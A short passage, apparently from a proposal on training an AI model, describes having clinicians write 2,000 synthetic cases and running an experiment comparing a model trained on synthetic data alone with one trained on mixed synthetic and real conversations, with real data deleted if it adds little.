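The clinicians should also write 2,000 synthetic cases based on the audit. These can cover people who would never turn on the setting, such as those who are paranoid or don't trust the company. To compare synthetic with real data, the company trains one version of the assistant on all 2,000 synthetic cases and another on 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 real ones. It runs each version three times and compares them mainly on indirect messages.

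If the version with real conversations uncovers clearly more hidden risk, the company has a reason to keep asking people to share them. If the two versions do about equally well, it should delete the real conversations and continue with the synthetic ones.
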